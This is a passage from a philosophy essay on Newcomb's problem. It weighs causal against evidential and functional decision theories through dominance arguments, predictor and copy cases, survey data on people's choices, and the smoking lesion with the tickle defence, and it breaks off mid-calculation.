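# Arguments for Acausal Decision Theories: Intuitions, Doubts about Causation, and the Exploitability of Causal Decision Theory

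## Newcomb's problem and the rival decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow from her options. Most decision theorists broadly agree that she should weight the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should count only what her act would bring about. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should go by how well she can expect to fare given that she performs the act, and so should also count facts that the act indicates but does not cause. An acausal decision theory is any theory, including EDT, that counts such non-causal links between act and outcome.

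In everyday decisions the theories nearly always agree, because an act is usually evidence for an outcome only because it causes that outcome. They disagree in some unusual cases, many of which involve someone who can predict what the agent will do. Philosophers have argued over these cases for more than fifty years. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds that they still have no consensus and partly blames vague definitions.

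### The problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that started the dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and has good reason to trust the forecast. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never, to her knowledge, been wrong about her, and has often been right about people like her in the same situation.

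| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yet nearly all one-boxers leave with a million dollars, and nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand. Later writers call a problem "Newcomblike" if it shares the feature that produces this conflict. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes that feature as an action providing evidence about the world beyond its causal effect.

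### The two formulas

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, measured from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number that measures how much she wants an outcome. In the examples here, one dollar is worth one unit of utility. To find the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by her credence that it will come about if she takes the option, then adds the results. If she thinks a ticket has a 30% chance of paying $100 and a 70% chance of paying nothing, its expected utility is 30.

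The phrase "if she takes the option" needs interpreting. The probability of a state S if she takes an act A can be read as the conditional probability P(S | A), which is P(S and A) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. But conditional probability measures evidence, not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads. The result makes heads on the next toss more probable, though the first toss does not influence the second.

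CDT therefore needs another reading, and the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, from *Causal decision theory* (1981), is convenient because it makes the comparison with EDT easy to see. Lewis starts from dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present act. Exactly one such hypothesis is true, and she has no influence over which. Two matter in Newcomb's problem. On K₁ the million is in the box, so that taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. On K₂ the box is empty, and the yields would be $0 and $1,000. With u for utility, and with the sum running over all the dependency hypotheses K, the two theories rank an act A by these quantities:

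EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A and K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

As Gallow points out in *Escaping the Cycle*, the only difference is that EDT conditions the probability of each hypothesis on the act and CDT does not. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who drew the contrast between the theories in 1978, described V as "news-value", a measure of how glad the agent should be to learn that she had performed the act. U measures how well the act can be expected to serve her ends. Statisticians draw a parallel distinction. Sjölander contrasts the average outcome among people who in fact do something with the average outcome if an outside intervention made everyone do it. Other versions of CDT replace dependency hypotheses with conditionals such as "if I took one box, the box would be full", but give the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

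Now suppose that the predictor is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes. For EDT the values are:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R is greater than 0.5005. For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box:

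U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy R can still affect p. An agent who trusts a 99% accurate predictor and is already 99% sure she will take both boxes should have a credence of only about 0.02 that the million is there. That lowers what she expects from both options by the same amount, so the gap remains $1,000.

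| Accuracy R | V(one box) | V(both boxes) | CDT's advantage for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The threshold comes from Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), which gives a more general version that allows the predictor to be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other. Let a be the agent's credence that the forecast is right given that she one-boxes, b her credence that it is right given that she two-boxes, and r the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. EDT favours one-boxing when a exceeds (1 − b) + r, or equivalently when the average of a and b exceeds (1 + r)/2. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. If a thousand dollars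 meant a tenth as much to the agent as a million, the threshold would be 0.55.

So a forecaster slightly better than a coin toss is enough to create the conflict. Lewis argued that the forecast could even come after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. He also argued that no forecast is needed, since the million could depend on what a rough replica of the agent, perhaps just another person, does in the same position. This led him to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two separated players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If each player thinks the other somewhat likely to choose as she does, each faces a Newcomb problem, with the other's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis thought such cases "deplorably common in real life", and his argument greatly weakens the complaint that the puzzle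 is too far-fetched to matter.

### The causal dominance argument

Lewis himself would take the thousand however reliable the predictor. The reasoning behind that choice does not need the CDT formula, and it is the main thing that any case for one-boxing has to overcome:

1. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and nothing the agent does now has any causal influence on which.
2. If it holds the million, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000.
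3. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing.
4. If one option does better than another whatever the facts outside the agent's causal influence, she should not take the worse one (causal dominance).
5. Therefore the agent should not take only the opaque box. She should take both.

The first three premises just restate the case, so anyone who accepts the case but rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 4. Causalists, the defenders of CDT, find that hard to accept, and a variant from Gallow shows why. An agent must choose between two boxes, one of which always holds $10 more than the other. Both boxes hold another $100 if a 90% accurate predictor foresaw her taking the poorer one. By the EDT formula, the poorer box is worth 90 and the richer box 20. She is playing for an orphan boy, Oliver, who can see inside the boxes but may not report what he sees. Oliver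 begs her to take the richer box, as he would whatever he saw. An agent who follows EDT knows that he is right about where the extra $10 is, cares only about his interests, and still takes the other box.

The phrase "outside the agent's causal influence" in premise 4 needs some defence, though, because an unrestricted dominance principle is plainly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying for his exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when it depends on whether he studies. A causalist concludes that dominance reasoning applies only to states that the act does not influence. An evidentialist, a defender of EDT, can instead conclude that it applies only to states whose probability is the same whichever act the agent performs. Both restrictions explain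 the student's mistake, since studying causes passing and also makes it more probable, so the example gives no reason to prefer one restriction to the other. They give different results in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it.

A perfect predictor does not resolve the dispute either. When R equals 1, the agent can seem to be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel, a causalist, replied that an agent who takes only the million-dollar box still gives up $1,000 she could have had.

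### Functional decision theory and the word "acausal"

Like EDT, functional decision theory (FDT) implies that an agent should one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to both CDT and EDT, noting that several earlier writers had explored similar ideas. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything computes that procedure. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a follower of CDT asks which physical act of hers would cause the best outcome, a follower of EDT asks which act would be the best news, and a follower of FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. An accurate predictor must have some model of how the agent decides, so when she imagines her procedure returning "one box", she also imagines the model returning it and the opaque box being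 full. FDT relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation between two systems that compute the same function. This relation is narrower than correlation, so FDT agrees with CDT rather than EDT in some other problems.

EDT and FDT can both accept premise 1 of the dominance argument in full: the contents of the box are already fixed, and the agent's choice does not cause them. Neither theory involves backward causation, though the word "acausal" might suggest it. On EDT her choice is relevant because it is evidence about the contents, and on FDT because the forecast and the choice both reflect one procedure. Leslie (1991) coined the term "quasi-causing" for a similar idea. If a person has an exact double in another half of the universe, then by throwing a stone here he can make certain that the double throws one there. Leslie was explicit that this is not true causation, but he thought it just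 as good for getting things done. Causalists and their critics disagree about whether it is.

### Sure losses and expected losses

Some arguments against CDT instead describe a series of offers that a follower of CDT would accept and that would cost her money. To assess these arguments, we need two terms from the wider theory of rationality.

A Dutch book is a set of bets or offers, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee her a loss. The classic example concerns credences. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.51 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.51 that it will not. She should be willing to pay 51 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if it rains and the other worth $1 if it does not. A bookie who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays back $1 whether or not it rains. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, each bet in such a set looks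 fair to the agent, and the loss appears only when somebody adds them up. If the bets come at different times, philosophers call the Dutch book diachronic.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her where she began but poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with A. He pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

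Either scheme counts against the victim's rationality only if the exploiter does not rely on inside knowledge, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. This requirement rules out many simple pumps, including the dean's, because an academic who foresaw all three swaps could stop after the first and keep C.

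An expected loss is weaker than either. Someone who pays $1 for a fair coin toss that returns $1.50 on heads loses 25 cents in expectation, but half the time she ends up 50 cents ahead. Whether a purchase loses money in expectation also depends on which probabilities are used, and causalists and evidentialists disagree about which ones should guide the choice. For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) suggest in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a Dutch book is arguably more convincing than an expected loss. If the agent ends up poorer in every possible case, she has lost money whichever probabilities are used.

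In Newcomb's problem itself, a follower of CDT does not lose money in any of these ways. She typically gets less than a one-boxer, but she still gains at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that she would not pay more than $1,000 to play, since she can work out that the opaque box will probably be empty. They also point out that earning less than some rival cannot by itself refute a theory, because for any theory one can invent a problem in which people are paid simply for following a different one. A case in which she hands over money she could have kept would be more damaging to CDT.

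### The arguments against CDT

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, briefly lists reasons to consider alternatives to CDT. One of them, the evidentialist's wager, concerns what to do when unsure which decision theory is correct. The others fall into three groups, each of which challenges a different part of the dominance argument.

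The first family of arguments appeals to intuitions about cases. Many people judge that one-boxing is the right choice in Newcomb's problem, and if they are right, premise 4 is false, however plausible it sounds in the abstract. Clifton also includes in this family defences of acausal theories in problems where their advice seems wrong. These defences matter because a critic of CDT who trusts intuitions about one case cannot reasonably ignore them in others.

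Premises 1 and 4 both depend on a distinction between what an agent causally influences and what she does not. Doubts about causation challenge this distinction. If nobody can explain it clearly, or say why a rational agent should care about it, it is a poor foundation for a theory of choice.

The remaining family is exploitation schemes, in which causal agents pay for things they could have declined. A critic can use these schemes against CDT without sharing anyone's intuitions about the million dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer list several ways a causalist could respond, from denying that anyone could set up such a scheme to repairing CDT so that it avoids the loss but still two-boxes. The most drastic is to give up causal dominance.

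## The case for taking one box

Critics of CDT attack the principle of causal dominance by describing cases in which following it seems clearly mistaken. They also point out that people who follow it in Newcomb's problem predictably end up poorer than those who don't. The two arguments are independent, because a judgement about a case could be right even if people's winnings don't prove which choice is rational.

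### A better predictor

One-boxing becomes more attractive as the predictor improves. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, 40% of one-boxers leave with nothing, and a guaranteed $1,000 looks worth having. If it is right 99.99% of the time, only one in 10,000 one-boxers leaves with nothing, and only one in 10,000 two-boxers gets the million. Many people find that they could not bring themselves to take both boxes when they would expect to get only $1,000 and know that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million.

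Nozick, who favoured two boxes, thought that high accuracy was crucial to the puzzle, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suspects that Nozick was wrong about what people would do. But if Nozick was right, people who two-box at 60% and one-box at 99.99% are following neither theory, since EDT favours one-boxing in both cases and CDT favours two-boxing in both. Whichever theory is true, they are wrong in one of the two cases. An evidentialist will say that they underrate modest correlations, and a causalist that a nearly infallible forecast tempts them to think, wrongly, that their choice affects it.

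### From a predictor to a copy

Lewis's argument that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem lets critics of CDT drop the predictor, who can seem to be arbitrarily rewarding irrationality. In Neal's version, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can cooperate by leaving the payment in place, or defect by secretly cancelling it and paying herself $1,000. Whatever Sue does, Alice ends up $1,000 richer by defecting, so according to CDT she should defect. But suppose her credence that Sue cooperates would be p + δ if she herself cooperated and p − δ if she defected. Cooperating then has the higher value for EDT when 2δ × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, that is, when δ exceeds 0.0005. Neal calculates that Alice's own choice is strong enough evidence to pass this low threshold unless she already knows as much about people like herself as she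 would from watching 1,000 of them choose, half one way and half the other.

Hofstadter (1985), a cognitive scientist, was uneasy about the standard argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so he sent the problem to twenty friends by letter. Two players who both cooperated would get $3 each, two who both defected would get $1 each, and a lone defector would get $5. Hofstadter observed that two people who reason alike will both be persuaded to defect and end up with a dollar each. This suggests that players who reason alike should cooperate, since they will all reach the same conclusion and cooperating pays each of them $3 per pairing instead of $1.

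The strength of this argument for cooperating depends on how many of the other players really do reason as she does. Suppose that her one answer is played against each of the other nineteen, that a cooperator gets nothing when paired with a defector, and that everyone who does not mirror her will defect. If seven of the nineteen mirror her, she earns $21 by cooperating and $19 by defecting. If only six do, she earns $18 by cooperating and still $19 by defecting.

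An exact copy removes this doubt. Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. Someone copies it, moves the copy so far away that no signal could pass between the two in time, and gives both identical inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Barring a malfunction, they will do the same thing, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. Likewise, if the agent writes a word on its whiteboard, the same word appears on the copy's whiteboard.

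Under CDT, the agent should still keep the thousand. If it is 99% sure that the copy will defect, the CDT formula gives an expected utility of 10,000 for cooperating and 11,000 for defecting. Yet the agent knows that anyone in its position who cooperates gets a million. A critic would say that the agent has no reason to expect either 10,000 or 11,000.

A causalist can answer that the agent has no more influence over the copy's choice than over the contents of the opaque box. If the copy is sending the million, the agent will get it and could have another $1,000 as well. The causalist can also object that if the program is in fact going to defect, "both cooperate" is as impossible as "one cooperates and one defects", so the critic cannot rule out the second and keep the first. But deliberation always involves options that the agent will turn out not to take. Before deciding, the agent knows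 that the mismatched outcomes are impossible, but not which of the two matching ones is. The judgement against CDT seems to me harder to explain away here than in Newcomb's problem, because nobody is forecasting anything or rewarding a particular choice.

### What people choose

Nozick put the problem to people early on, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes his report that they "seem to divide almost evenly", with each half thinking the other silly. In later counts, the split varies a good deal depending on who is asked.

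| Respondents | Year | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 652 readers of *Scientific American* | 1974 | 74% | 26% |
| 40 participants in an experiment by Shafir and Tversky | 1992 | 65% | 35% |
| 931 philosophers | 2009 | 21% | 31% |
| 1,071 philosophers | 2020 | 31% | 39% |
| 48 decision theorists | 2020 | 21% | 73% |

The magazine's readers chose to write in after Martin Gardner discussed the problem there, so they are not a random sample of the public. In the 2009 survey of philosophers, nearly half the respondents picked neither side, most often because they did not know the problem well enough. The 2020 figures, from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, leave such people out, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. (PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the 2020 one-box share more exactly, as 31.19%.) Among respondents who did pick a side, the share of one-boxers barely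 changed, from 40% in 2009 to 39% in comparable departments in 2020.

Decision theorists favour taking two boxes by more than three to one. That may be because they understand the problem better, or because people who find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become decision theorists. Either way, when a critic of CDT appeals to intuition, much of the public will agree with her but few experts will.

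The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suspected that one-boxing results from what they called "quasi-magical thinking". As Neal recounts, they told participants that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. They also said that 92% of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of those who took both. There was no such program, and the stakes were about a dollar. The same researchers had seen quasi-magical thinking in Prisoner's Dilemmas, where some people cooperated when they did not know the other player's move, though they would have defected on learning it, whatever it was. If Shafir and Tversky were right, the popular judgement in favour of one-boxing comes from uncertainty and is poor evidence against causal dominance.

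### A predictor that someone could build

Neal, a statistician who defends two-boxing, thinks the dispute has lasted because people argue about the problem without a concrete idea of how the prediction is made. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a leading evidentialist, had dismissed the problem as science fiction that no real person will ever face. Neal replies that EDT and CDT give different recommendations even when predictions are only modestly accurate, and that a well-funded experimenter with few scruples could achieve such accuracy today.

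The experimenter sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups differ on average in nearly every habit, so they will almost certainly differ in how often they one-box. To measure this, he has to trick a sample of people into believing that they face a predictor of a certain accuracy. He then checks whether he could have predicted their choices that accurately. If not, he tries a lower figure on a new sample, and repeats this until he can achieve the accuracy he announces, after which he no longer has to deceive participants.

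Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the experimenter forecasts the majority choice in each category, he correctly forecasts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can equalise these rates at 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one.

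A participant must also have reason to think that the 77% applies to her. Neal illustrates how this can fail with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates all favour two boxes. Before she decides, she can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty. Her decision gives her no further evidence about its contents, so she should take both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT.

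If a participant does not know her category, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant, the overall accuracy applies to her exactly. If she knows her category but not how its members tend to choose, it usually applies approximately. In one of Neal's examples, the overall accuracy is 0.7, and a participant who knows that she belongs to a category containing 80% of people should give the forecast a 0.717 chance of being right. One in the remaining 20% should give it 0.631. Both figures are high enough for EDT to favour one-boxing. Private knowledge is a more serious threat to the argument, because a participant who has just thought of an unusual argument for two boxes may doubt that any predictor could have foreseen it. Neal accepts that only a trial could settle how often this would happen, but he needs the set-up only to be easy to imagine.

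To show what a participant should do, Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their food and the books they have read. A predictor forecasts the townspeople's choices with 80% accuracy, perhaps from church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant doesn't know what the forecasts are based on. Neal thinks that if she knew exactly how her choice and the forecast were linked, she would plainly do best to take both boxes, whatever the link was. He concludes that she should take both even without knowing.

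Ahmed rejects this last step, which the philosopher John Pollock had also used. The participant's choice is evidence about the opaque box only until she learns the facts, so she faces different problems before and after learning them, and these may have different answers. To insist that the answers match is to assume that evidence without causal influence is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. Ahmed seems right about the logic, because the step is causal dominance again, with causal histories in place of the contents of the box. But the town example also appeals directly to intuition, and leaving $1,000 on the table because of a possible connection with bowling scores is much less tempting than leaving it there because a near-infallible being has predicted the choice.

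### One forecast for everybody

In Neal's "impersonal" variant, the predictor does not forecast individual choices at all. It estimates what share of a population would one-box. If the share is more than half, everyone in the population finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is less than half, everyone finds the box empty. A participant knows that the share is either 80% or 20% and at first thinks these equally likely. If she regards herself as typical, her own choice is a sample of one. By Bayes' rule, her credence that the share is 80%, given that she one-boxes, is:

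(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Likewise, her credence that the box is empty, given that she two-boxes, is 0.8. She would have the same credences if an 80% accurate predictor had predicted her own choice, so EDT again favours one-boxing. Yet within any one population, every two-boxer gets $1,000 more than every one-boxer. One-boxers expect to get more than two-boxers expect to get, but only because each takes her own choice as a sign of what most people do.

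The variant is awkward for EDT, but less so when there are several populations. Suppose the predictor visits many populations of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Four-fifths of all one-boxers then come from populations with full boxes, so one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal notices the same effect in Prisoner's Dilemmas between members of the same group, where cooperators can do better on average because they tend to come from cooperative groups. He replies that nobody controls which group she belongs to, but an evidentialist can agree and still want to learn that she belongs to a group that does well.

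### When the predictor has to simulate the chooser

Neal gives a different answer for predictors that are almost never wrong. Someone's choice may depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks, so he argues that an accuracy like 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of her thoughts. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and a participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

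Say that she gives each possibility a credence of one half and that, even if she is the simulation, she wants the real person to get the money. One-boxing costs the real person $1,000 if she is real and gains the real person $1,000,000 if she is simulated. So for CDT:

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

CDT and EDT now agree on one box, and the common judgement about near-certain predictors is no longer evidence against CDT. Neal adds that if the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing.

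CDT recommends taking one box here only if the participant cares about the real person, though Neal finds it bizarre to be indifferent to someone so like oneself. He also concedes that such accurate simulation may be impossible, and that a purist could refuse to call the case a Newcomb problem because the participant cannot be sure that the predictor has already filled the box. Then, he says, there are no Newcomb problems with near-perfect predictors, and judgements about them matter little.

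Neal's reasoning leaves much of the first argument unanswered. He accepts that many people would one-box even when the predictor is 90% accurate. That accuracy doesn't require simulation, so he has to rely on the case of the Norwegians and Italians there. His reasoning also doesn't help CDT with the exact copy, because neither program exists to help the other and each seeks money only for itself. According to CDT, keeping the $1,000 makes the agent $1,000 richer whichever room it is in, so its uncertainty about which copy it is makes no difference. Neal points out that a predictor could easily duplicate an artificial intelligence, but he sets such agents aside because he is unsure that the right choice for them is the right choice for a human. A causalist who does not set them aside has to say that defecting against one's exact double is rational.

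### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The second argument takes its name from a taunt that a one-boxer, holding her million, might direct at a two-boxer who claims to be the rational one. It can be set out in three lines:

1. One-boxers foreseeably end up richer, on average, than two-boxers.
2. If an agent cares only about money, and people who take one option foreseeably end up richer on average than people who take another, she should not take the other.
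3. Therefore an agent who cares only about money should not take both boxes.

The first premise follows from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about 90% of each group:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box full | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $1,001,000 |
| Box empty | 100 people get $0 | 900 people get $1,000 |
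| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Causalists accept these figures and reject the second premise. Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards people whom it expects to be irrational, then irrational people will be rich but still irrational. Lewis, in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981), added that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), allowed that a two-boxer may envy one-boxers. She can wish she were the sort of person who is left a million and still think that, being who she is, she was right to take the thousand.

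All three in effect compare people within a row of the table. Two-boxers did better than one-boxers both among people who faced a full box and among people who faced an empty one. One-boxers did better overall only because most of them faced a full box.

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reach a similar answer without causal dominance, which they reject because of other cases. They define the actual value of an option as the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know the actual value of either option, but she knows that taking both boxes has the higher one. On their view, a rational choice should aim at the higher actual value. This gives the causalist a reason to care about being richer than one would otherwise have been, which is different from being richer than other people.

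Ahmed and Huw Price, in *Arntzenius on "Why Ain'cha Rich?"* (2012), put the argument in terms of acts instead of kinds of people. They say one-boxing "has a better average return" than two-boxing: $950,000 against $51,000 with the 95% accurate predictor they imagine. This makes the appeal to luck less convincing. An agent at the boxes does not know which row she is in and cannot choose by row, but she can foresee the average return to each act. An evidentialist can also question whether the two groups had different opportunities, since everyone received the same offer from a predictor following the same rule. Their opportunities differ only if we classify them by what was already in the box, which a causalist does because the agent cannot influence it.

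Each side relies on a comparison that the other accepts as true but thinks irrelevant. The second premise has a further weakness, since evidentialists would not want to apply it everywhere. If both boxes were transparent, most evidentialists would take both, and they too would foreseeably end up poorer than people who leave the thousand behind. On the other hand, causalists are not quite fair when they say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because it pays people for the act it expects, whatever leads them to it.

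### What it means for a theory to do better

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without saying what makes a theory better. The EDT and CDT formulas cannot settle which theory is better, because they rank acts rather than theories, and each uses its own standard. He proposes scoring every theory by the average utility people would have if an official got a whole population to follow it, for example through education.

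CDT scores at least as well as EDT by this measure if people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and if the theory they follow affects their utility only through what it leads them to do. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the predictor may detect which theory someone follows and decide whether to fill the box on that basis.

Let c be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, and e the same probability if everyone follows EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, the average winnings are:

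Everyone follows CDT: 1,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000,000

Everyone follows EDT: (1 − e) × 1,000,000

CDT therefore scores higher when c − e is less than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million, and EDT scores higher when it is greater. Sjölander concludes that neither theory always does better in Newcomb's problem, because the result depends on how much switching theories would change the forecast.

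This depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts, not just on its track record. A predictor that goes by age and birthplace might be right about 90% of people today. But if the official converted everyone to CDT, the forecasts would stay the same because people's ages and birthplaces would. Everyone would be $1,000 better off than under EDT, and the predictor would lose its accuracy. A predictor that reads people's eye movements or brain activity might detect the conversion. If that raised the probability of a two-boxing forecast by only one percentage point, people would average $9,000 less under CDT than under EDT. Neal's experimenter could be either kind of predictor, since he could sort people by whether they have taken a philosophy course, and the official might well teach decision theory in such courses.

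A causalist can accept this verdict and still take both boxes. The official acts before the predictor does, so changing the theory people follow can causally affect what the boxes contain. Likewise, a follower of CDT would have a causal reason to take a course that turned her into a one-boxer before the predictor examined her, provided it raised her chance of a full box by more than 0.001. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT gives her no reason to leave the thousand behind.

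## The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Critics of EDT favour the smoking lesion, a case most people find easier to judge than Newcomb's problem. EDT seems to recommend avoiding harmless acts that are merely signs of something bad. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Most evidentialists agree that such a policy would be foolish, but many deny that EDT recommends it.

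### The case against EDT

Suppose that a lesion (or, in some versions, a gene) causes lung cancer and separately makes people likely to smoke, but that smoking itself does not cause lung cancer. Someone believes this, would enjoy smoking, and dreads cancer. Should he smoke? Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls it "Big Tobacco's Dream", since cigarette makers once hoped that the real correlation between smoking and lung cancer had an explanation of this kind.

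Cavalcanti (2009) gives a numerical example in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*. Fred believes that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have the gene, that nearly everyone with the gene develops lung cancer, and that hardly anyone else does. He assigns a utility of 1 to smoking and −100 to cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | probability 0.2, utility −99 | probability 0.8, utility 1 |
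| Abstain | probability 0.02, utility −100 | probability 0.98, utility 0 |

If Fred puts these probabilities straight into the EDT formula, he gets:

V(smoke) = 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19

V(abstain) = 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2

So he should abstain. For CDT, let g be his credence that he has the gene, and treat the gene as certain to cause cancer:

U(smoke) = g × (−99) + (1 − g) × 1 = 1 − 100g

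U(abstain) = −100g

Smoking comes out ahead by 1 whatever g is. Causalists point out that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with good genes in place of the million and the pleasure of smoking in place of the thousand. Abstaining gives up a sure benefit for the sake of a fact that Fred cannot influence. Causalists argue that if this is a mistake, so is leaving the thousand behind in Newcomb's problem.

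Sjölander uses the lesion as his running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, and statisticians use the term "confounding" for the error of reading such a correlation as an effect. Some people disagree, and the online essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* maintains that evidential reasoning is right even in the medical cases. But evidentialists more commonly respond that Fred has used the wrong probabilities.

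### The tickle defence

EDT tells an agent to use her own credences, which should take account of everything she knows. The figures of 20% and 2% describe smokers and non-smokers in general, and Fred knows more about himself than that. In particular, he can tell whether he craves a cigarette. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this point in the early 1980s into what became known as the tickle defence, the "tickle" being the craving:

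1. The gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke.
2. The agent knows, before deciding, whether she has this desire.
3. Among people with the same desire, those who smoke are no more likely to have the gene than those who abstain.
4. So, given what she already knows, smoking would be no further evidence that she has the gene.
5. Smoking is therefore no worse news about cancer than abstaining, and since she would enjoy it, EDT tells her to smoke.

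To see the correlation disappear, take 2,000 smokers and 2,000 non-smokers who match Fred's figures and divide them by whether they feel a strong craving:

| | Smokers with the gene | Non-smokers with the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Strong craving | 399 of 1,900 (21%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |
| No strong craving | 1 of 100 (1%) | 19 of 1,900 (1%) |
| Everyone | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |

The bottom row shows the original correlation between smoking and the gene, but the two rows above it show none. Smokers have the gene more often only because most of them have the craving. Some people with the craving abstain, perhaps because cigarettes are expensive or a partner objects, but these reasons are unrelated to the gene.

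If Fred feels the craving, his credence that he has the gene should be 0.21 whether he smokes or not:

V(smoke) = 0.21 × (−99) + 0.79 × 1 = −20

V(abstain) = 0.21 × (−100) + 0.79 × 0 = −21

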